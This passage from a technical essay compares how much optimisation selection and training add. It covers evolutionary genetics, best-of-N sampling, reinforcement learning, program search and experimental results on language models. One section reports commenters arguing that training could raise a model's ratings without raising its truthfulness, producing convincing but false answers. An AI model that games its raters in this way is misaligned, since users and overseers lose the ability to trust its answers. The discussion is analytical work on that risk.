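The limit of about one bit per generation can fail when organisms reproduce sexually. The physicist David MacKay showed this in 1999 with a simple model. Each genome is a string of G positions, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives.

In a random population, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4·√G positions. The survivors then mix their genes, which restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much. For G = 100 million positions, the gain is about 4,000 positions per generation. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains roughly 1 bit per generation.

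A gain of 4,000 good positions raises their share from 50% to 50.004%. The KL divergence from random genomes is then only 0.46 bits per genome, not 4,000, which is within the one-bit limit. But the divergence grows with the square of the number of generations. After 100 generations, 50.4% of positions are good and the divergence is about 4,600 bits, even though selection has eliminated only half the population in each generation.

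If each individual had one parent, 100 successive rounds of selecting one individual in two could add at most 100 bits to a line of descent. With two parents, an individual has four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and selection acted on all of them. Sex can therefore combine the results of many separate choices in one genome.

Sex invalidated another of Yudkowsky's calculations. Copying errors damage about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. He concluded that 1 bit of selection per generation could maintain at most 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But his own simulation produced a different result, and Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of maintainable information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. One death can remove many harmful mutations, because the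 individuals that die tend to carry more of them than average. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, though he still thought that the slow pace of actual evolution was consistent with about one bit per generation.

Watkins derives the same inverse-square law in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a geneticist, Alice, who breeds fruit flies in a prison cell and sends a message through her choice of which ones reproduce. She then releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount of information that selection has put into the genome is the amount Bob can learn from it about her choices.

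For a mutation rate u per position, Watkins finds that a large, freely mixing population can carry about 0.11/u² bits. When u is one in a thousand, that is about 115,000 bits, compared with about 700 for a short genome that selection keeps free of errors. The larger figure requires a very long genome in which selection affects each position only slightly. Without sex, the limit is on the order of log(population size)/u, so an asexual population would have to be impossibly large to carry as much.

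### The dispute over additive fitness

Worden rejects MacKay's result because it treats fitness as a sum of contributions from each DNA base. How well a protein works depends on how it folds, which isn't such a sum. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. Worden therefore says that fitness is at least a product, and that MacKay's model applies to no living species.

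The objection about proteins is strong, but the one about products is weaker. Taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum without changing the ranking, and keeping the fitter half depends only on the ranking. If each good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01, the ranking still depends only on the number of good genes. The difficulty arises when one wrong part makes the others useless or changes which versions of them are best.

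Geneticists call such interactions epistasis. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how much epistasis matters in the NK model, a standard model of evolution. A population starts from a random genome and improves by one mutation at a time until no single change helps. Without interactions, it always reaches the best possible genome by changing about three-quarters of the positions. If every position interacts with every other, a population with a genome of 5 million positions gets stuck after only about 17 beneficial mutations.

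The stuck genome is almost entirely random, yet any change to it would lower fitness. Counting two bits for each position that selection now protects would give a total of 10 million bits, although selection has changed only about one position in 300,000. Peck and Waxman therefore reject this way of counting.

A genome whose positions don't interact is like the lock that clicks for each digit, because selection can act on each position separately. When all the positions interact, a partly correct genome gives almost no indication of which further changes lead to the best one. Real organisms are somewhere in between. Peck and Waxman call epistasis (interaction between genes) ubiquitous, but traits such as height depend on thousands of genes with small effects that roughly add up.

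Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on how genes interact. They apply the chain rule to the whole population instead of a single line of descent. Each new individual requires a choice of one or two parents, and each choice can add at most C bits, the KL divergence between choosing parents by fitness and choosing them at random. A population of N individuals can therefore gain at most

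k · N · C bits per generation,

where k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection chooses both parents. If half the population fails to breed and the rest breed equally, C is 1 bit. The early limits were lower by a factor of about N because they described populations without random fluctuations, which hides the advantage of weak selection.

For example, a variant that starts in one individual has a 1/N chance of taking over the population without selection. Weak selection gives it a slight advantage in every generation and can add as many as N bits per unit of cost. Very strong selection can make the variant take over in a single generation by preventing all other individuals from reproducing, but this adds only one bit per unit of cost. Most of the effect of such strong selection is to make the variant spread faster, which doesn't change the final genome.

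With an effective population of 10,000 and modest selection (C = 0.03), the limit allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Their result rules out the old one-bit limit as a general law, but it doesn't show that real species evolve faster than one bit per generation.

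Stronger selection can slow evolution when survival depends partly on luck. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models many offspring competing for fewer places, with random noise in the trait that determines survival. Over a range of noise levels, evolution is fastest at an intermediate strength of selection. Similarly, best-of-N with a poor scorer can give worse answers as the number of candidates grows. In this model, sexual populations always evolve more slowly than asexual ones, the opposite of MacKay's result, so whether sex speeds up evolution depends on the details of the model.

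### How training goes further

Reinforcement learning also trains a language model in stages, because each batch of answers changes the model that produces the next. In OpenAI's 2022 post, Hilton and Gao report that reinforcement learning typically moved the model about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 answers to every prompt to move that far, whereas a trained model needs only one. They conclude that best-of-N gains more per nat when the total is small, but that reinforcement learning uses less computation when the total is large.

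One simple way to train a model is on answers chosen by best-of-N, as Beirami and colleagues mention was done for Meta's language model Llama 2. Suppose training is perfect, so that one draw from the new model has the same distribution as the best of ten from the old one. The best of ten draws from the new model is then equivalent to the best of 100 from the old one. After five rounds, each using only ten draws per training example, a single draw is equivalent to the original model's best-of-100,000, which is 10.5 nats away from the original.

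Training can also combine the good parts of different answers, as sex does with genomes. Suppose each answer involves thirty independent yes-or-no choices, the model makes each one at random, and the score is the number it gets right. The best of 1,000 answers gets about 24 right, but those answers contain enough information to find all thirty correct choices. For each choice, the answers that got it right score one point more on average than those that didn't, and the random error in this comparison is only about 0.17 points. A model that learns from these comparisons can write the perfect answer every time, although the original model would have written it about one time in a billion. The trained model is 20.8 nats from the original.

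This works because the score gives partial credit. If it rewarded only perfect answers, the chance that any of the 1,000 answers earned a reward would be about one in a million, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Training on the best of ten has the same difficulty when answers can only pass or fail, because at least one has to pass before the model can learn to pass more often. Experiments are needed to determine whether training in practice adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

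### Is selection safer than training?

Hilton and Gao write in OpenAI's post that "not all nats are equal." Selection and training can move a model by the same number of nats but carry very different risks. Training can make a very rare answer common within a few nats, as with the one-in-a-billion answer earlier, but selection can't do this with a feasible number of draws.

Commenters in an online discussion of AI alignment disagreed about whether this makes selection safer. One worried that training could break the link between how highly people rate an answer and whether it is true. A model might have somewhat separate internal mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing answers that raters like, and training could strengthen only the second. Selection can't do this because it leaves the model unchanged, so among answers with the same rating, the true ones remain as common as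 before.

The commenter gave an example with two normally distributed quantities that are positively correlated, which we can think of as an answer's rating and its truthfulness. Picking the highest-rated of 1,000 answers also tends to produce an unusually truthful one. But one could instead change the model so that every rating goes up and truthfulness stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 5.91 nats can have these effects:

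| How the distribution changes | Gain in rating | Gain in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 answers | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Ideal training with a penalty on KL divergence | 3.44 | 1.72 |
| Training that raises only the ratings | 2.98 | 0 |

Gains are in standard deviations. The ideal training in the second row produces the target distribution that soft best-of-N approaches. Beirami and colleagues note that this distribution is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with such a penalty. The training also leaves the share of true answers at each rating unchanged. In this example, training would be no worse than selection if it reached that optimum. The danger is that it ends at a different distribution, which achieves high ratings in another way.

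Another commenter doubted that this would matter much in practice and guessed that training would strengthen both mechanisms, the one for high ratings slightly more. They accepted that reinforcement learning often finds text more than 30 nats from what the original model would write. Nobody will ever choose among the 10 trillion answers needed to get that far by selection. But if someone could, the commenter saw no clear reason to think the result would be safe, since the highest-rated answer might be extremely convincing and false.

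The first commenter agreed that selection can fail in this way if one selects hard enough, and claimed only that 30 nats of training could be worse than 30 nats of selection. Both risks are smaller if people can accept a good enough answer instead of needing the most convincing one a model could write.

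## Measured contributions of generator and selector

Most of the numbers so far come from invented examples. To measure the two contributions in a real system, one can change the generator while keeping the selector fixed, or keep the generator fixed and change the number of candidates or how the selector chooses among them. This works best on tasks with an automatic check, such as running a program on test cases, because the check is close to a perfect scorer.

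### Repeated sampling with an automatic check

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Their tasks included math word problems, formal proofs, programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). For the bug reports, they made up to 250 attempts at each, and every attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

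Coverage after N draws, which papers often call pass@N, is the success rate of a perfect selector. The selection bits are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of coverage to the single-draw success rate. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on four sets of math problems, shown in the last four rows here.

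| Generator and test | One draw | N draws | N | Rise (bits) | log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 256 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MinervaMath | 24.4% | 80.9% | 256 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
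| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 256 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 256 | 0.6 | 8.0 |

The table shows how much of the log₂ N limit turned into solved problems. No measured rise could exceed that limit, because it is a theorem. On most of these tests, the generator's single-attempt success rate was already too high for selection to add the full log₂ N bits. A model that fixes 15.9% of bugs in one attempt can gain at most 2.7 bits before it fixes all of them, and 250 attempts provided 1.8 bits.

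AIME, an American high-school math contest, is one of the few tests with an obvious reference measure, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing therefore succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. Relative to that baseline, a single draw from Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplies 6.2 bits, and a perfect selector with 256 draws adds 2.8, so the generator contributes about two-thirds of the total.

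Coverage is a flawed measure of ability because repeated guessing also raises it. When only the final answer is checked, 256 random guesses at an AIME problem would include the right answer 23% of the time. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the 57% coverage that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached on MATH. On CodeContests, where a guess can't pass the tests, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem, including one with 12 billion parameters. Guessing matters less for better models. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, they found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

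### What an average over problems hides

Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 50% of the time and the other half once in a billion attempts. With 256 draws, average success rises from 25% to 50%, which looks like 1 bit of selection. You can't see from this average that selection has multiplied the chance of success on the hard half by 256, the full 8 bits, or that the chance is still only about one in four million.

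Gemma-2B found no correct program for 93% of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each. The 8.5 bits in the table come entirely from the other 7%, which it solved about once in 350 attempts on average. Failing 10,000 times on a problem shows only that a model's success rate on it is probably below 0.03%. The rate could be one in 50,000 or one in 10^50, and more sampling would help only in the first case.

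Coverage averaged over a test tends to follow a smooth curve. Brown and colleagues modeled the logarithm of coverage after k draws as a·k^b, where a and b are both negative. The formula fit most models and tasks well, but it fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on formal proofs.

For a single problem, the curve is much steeper, rising from 5% to 95% with about sixty times as many draws. The average curve rises more gradually because success rates vary widely between problems. The fitted formula also approaches 100% as k grows, so extending it to larger budgets assumes that no problem is practically out of reach.

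### How many draws a weaker generator needs

With the checker, tools and prompts held fixed, any difference in single-attempt success comes from the generator. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% of the bugs in one attempt, GPT-4o fixed 24.0% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9%. Claude's advantage over DeepSeek was 0.75 bits, so DeepSeek needed at least two attempts to match it. Five attempts brought DeepSeek to 29.6%. At the prices of the time, five DeepSeek attempts at every bug cost $10.80 in total, compared with $51 for one Claude attempt at each.

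The best model size for a fixed amount of computation depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, grade-school problems and formal proofs, because it could make many more attempts with the same computation. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of draws. Within a family of models, the curves had nearly the same shape and were mainly just shifted sideways. A weaker model in the family therefore needs roughly the same multiple of a stronger model's draws to reach any given coverage. The base-2 logarithm of that multiple is the stronger model's proposal bits relative to the weaker model.

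This measure fails when the weaker model never succeeds. The Pythia models each made over a million attempts on CodeContests without writing one correct program. Gemma-2B's average success rate is therefore probably at least 80 times theirs, a gap of more than 6 bits, but an upper limit can't be determined from these data. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code. That is a guess, because the two families also differ in other ways, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the cause.

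### Replacing the model in program search

In program search, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and good ones go back into the prompt for the next proposals. Google DeepMind (2025) applied its AlphaEvolve system to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Such a system selects in stages, so the logarithm of the total number of programs doesn't limit how much it can optimize, and we can't tell from the results alone how much the language model contributed.

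The cleanest replacement of the generator comes from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes a search for a set of 3,003 vectors that satisfy certain constraints. A fixed program, which the team called the skeleton, adds vectors one at a time, and the search looks for a function that decides which to try first. The team kept everything else the same and changed only the source of new functions:

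- With Codey, Google's code-writing model, two of five runs found the full set.
- With StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, none of five did, though it still found sets large enough to improve on a previous mathematical record.
- With random edits to the code and no language model, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. A successful search took about two million.

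The comparison favored the random edits, because the team had designed them with known good solutions in mind and kept adding operations by hand so that the edits could produce those solutions. The language model clearly mattered here, since 25 times as many proposals didn't make up for its absence. Five runs per model are too few to rank the two language models by success rate. If two of the ten runs would have succeeded with either model, both would be Codey runs 22% of the time.

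Results also got worse when the team kept Codey but removed other parts. No run found the full set when the team drew independent programs from the original prompt and kept the best, which is ordinary best-of-N, or when it removed the skeleton. The random edits did better than the team had expected, which it credits to the skeleton and the staged search. On a harder problem, only 4 of 140 runs found a record set of 512 points, so picking the best of those runs itself contributed about 5 bits.

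Another FunSearch result is better evidence of bias in the proposals. In a smaller version of the vector problem, three of five runs found a complete set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. The test gave no credit for symmetry, and the chance that three random complete sets would all be symmetric is less than one in a million, so the bias toward symmetry must come from how the system proposes solutions. Some of it may come from searching for short programs, which tend to produce regular patterns, rather than from the language model.

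#### Simpler searches with the same models

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) varied the search and kept the generator nearly fixed. They compared the open-source system ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first method was best-of-N. The second sampled a batch of programs, randomly selected some that ran successfully, added them to the next prompt, and repeated this for a few rounds. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

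Best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. Elaborate selection therefore made little difference here, though the comparison is not perfectly controlled because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and used some cheaper Gemini models alongside the strongest.

The team's instructions to the model mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains hints from experts, such as placing circles at the corners. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three with a plainer prompt. In another problem, all the methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. People did that rewriting, so some of the success of program search came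 from neither the generator nor the selector.

Developers of the more complex systems report larger benefits from them. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found that choosing programs to build on by score worked better than choosing them at random. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used the same 30-billion-parameter model throughout and found that a naive search needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to find an equally good packing of 26 circles, so the full system's gain on that problem was equivalent to a little over one doubling of the number of evaluations.

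The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Both systems' developers ran these tests on circle packing, and best-of-N also did worst on circle packing in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues. Gradual improvement of an existing program helps on some problems, and circle packing seems to be one of them. But an elaborate procedure may still add nothing. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that must predict the result of each change and fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with what happened. The extra structure made no difference when the researchers compared the agent with a minimal loop.

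Poor ideas can also limit a search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that 100 rounds of evolution alone raised one score only slightly, from 0.791 to 0.797. The researchers suggest that the quality of new ideas may be a bottleneck, so their system searches the literature before it writes code.

None of these experiments measures the generator's contribution in bits. That would require knowing how often the model writes a program of a given quality before any selection, and for a record-breaking program the rate is too low to measure. AlphaEvolve is also closed-source, so outsiders can't replace its model and rerun it. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere, while the simple methods found one of 438. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge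 in its prompts, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of the gap each explains.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with an automatic check as the reward adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models' coverage on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after training.

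The trained models did better with a single draw, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of draws. On one math test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 draws. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training concentrates probability on solutions the original model already produces and loses some others.

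In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training raised success rates about as much as doubling the number of draws from one to two. Training with GRPO, a standard algorithm, raised single-draw success from 64.5% to 77.5% on MATH-500 and from 28.5% to 39.6% on OlympiadBench. With two draws and a perfect checker, the untrained model reached 76.2% and 38.5%. On AIME 2025, two draws from the untrained model did slightly better than one from the trained model. The big practical difference is that the trained model needs no checker when someone uses it.

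Under a stricter scoring rule, some of that gain comes from the model learning to put its answer in the expected place, not from getting better at mathematics. When Chen and colleagues instead counted an answer as correct if the right result appeared in any of the boxes the model drew around its answers, the untrained model's scores rose on every test.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Yue and colleagues checked that lucky guesses didn't explain the original models' coverage. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The programming results support the same conclusion, because guessing is almost impossible there.

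The evidence that the trained model's solutions already exist in the original model is weaker. It comes from perplexity, which measures how predictable the solutions were to the original model, averaged over all tokens. The solutions were about as predictable as the original model's own most typical ones. But the test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a single rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the original model would produce only once in a million attempts, that step accounts for 20 bits but raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

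Coverage depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. In both studies, sampling at each step was limited to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs any other token has a probability of exactly zero, so no number of draws will produce it. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model to match the original's, the original still had higher coverage.

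#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen and colleagues accept the fall in coverage but explain it differently. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 draws would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't raise its coverage at 256 draws, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model writes. In their experiments, 15 more passes through the training problems raised single-draw success on two tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 draws fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

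They followed the problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so total coverage fell. Part of any such gain is luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. Chen and colleagues analyze this noise separately.

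In a more convincing test, the model was trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and its coverage at 256 draws rose above the original model's on the harder tests. With no correct answers to imitate, the model learned by making its wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for all other answers. A refined version of the method raised coverage on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more of the test's 30 problems. On the other three tests, coverage stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's.

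Standard GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it can't learn from problems where every attempt scores the same. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find the problems at the edge of what the model can solve, train the model on solutions to about 20 of them, and then apply reinforcement learning.

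Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average coverage at 256 draws by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. The gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the method also gives the model solutions from outside. The gain is consistent with another result from Yue and colleagues, who found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had higher coverage than the original model at every number of draws.

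#### Larger gains on other tasks

*KARL* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning to search for information over many steps. One attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the original, and its best of two beat the original's best of 16. The training was therefore worth about 3 bits, more than in the math experiments. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new abilities, but in the experiments by Yue and colleagues the original models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 attempts are too few to rule out the same result here.

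In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved a maze with two or more turns, even with 512 draws. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. Since it had no successes in 512 draws, its original success rate on a given maze was probably below 0.6%, so training added at least 4 bits.

The paper concludes that the original model would never produce a valid solution, however many draws it was given, but 512 failures can't establish that. If each step goes in one of four directions, a program that moves at random would solve about 39% of five-step mazes within 512 attempts. The original model solved none, so its proposal bits were negative relative to random moves. Training may have removed a harmful bias as much as it taught the model to navigate.

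*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right at different stages of training. Training first strengthens tokens that already have high probability, which narrows the range of solutions. If it continues long enough, those tokens stabilize and training can begin to raise the probability of promising tokens that were rare at first. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which 15 more passes made coverage worse, but that experiment reused the same problems, so it may be weak evidence about longer training on new ones.

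For ordinary training runs on math problems, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues, since most of the measured gain came from solutions the original model could already find. This evidence doesn't support a general limit on reinforcement learning, because most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in much larger runs would outperform the original models at every number of draws.

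### From coverage to a chosen answer

Brown and colleagues also measured what happens on math problems when the selector doesn't have the answer key. They tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the results were:

| Draws | Coverage | Best accuracy from a real selector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
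| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

Taking 100 times as many draws allows up to 6.6 more bits of selection. Coverage rose by 0.25 bits, because it was already near its ceiling, and accuracy rose by 0.03 bits. For 57% of the problems, the batch of 10,000 draws contained a correct answer that the selector failed to return. Both columns used the same generator, so the selectors account for the whole gap. Low accuracy in a complete system therefore doesn't by itself show that its generator is weak.

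The loss is easier to see on a single question, without averaging. Rakhsha and colleagues drew 1,400 answers to one multiple-choice math question from a small model that was right 30% of the time. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N would succeed 97% of the time using ten draws. With their reward model, it stayed below 80% however many answers it drew, because some wrong answers scored as highly as the correct ones. Selection therefore added at most 1.4 of a possible 1.7 bits.

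Better selectors should be able to close some of this gap. Brown and colleagues found that the solutions they read were mostly sound, even on problems the model rarely got right, so there is sound reasoning for a checker to detect. They didn't test whether a checker could pick a sound solution out of thousands of flawed ones.

Noise in the test can also make a selector's choice look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues used automatic search to design scaffolds for solving AIME problems, where a scaffold is a program that combines several calls to a language model. Each search kept the scaffold with the highest average over three runs. The winners scored lower when the team ran them ten more times on the same problems. On different AIME problems, their accuracy dropped sharply, and a simple hand-designed majority vote beat all of them.

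Automatic checks can give wrong results. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known solutions in Python had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass or fail the same code on different runs. If a wrong fix has a 1% chance of passing such a test, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong fixes will pass. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the problems with inconsistent tests, so those tests didn't cause the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

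No comparable measurement exists for questions without a single correct answer, such as how to get wine out of a rug. People or reward models have to judge each answer, so an experimenter can't easily tell whether a batch had no good answer or the selector missed one. Answer keys can also contain errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the key at least once in 10,000 attempts on all but one of 128 grade-school problems, and the key for that problem turned out to be wrong.
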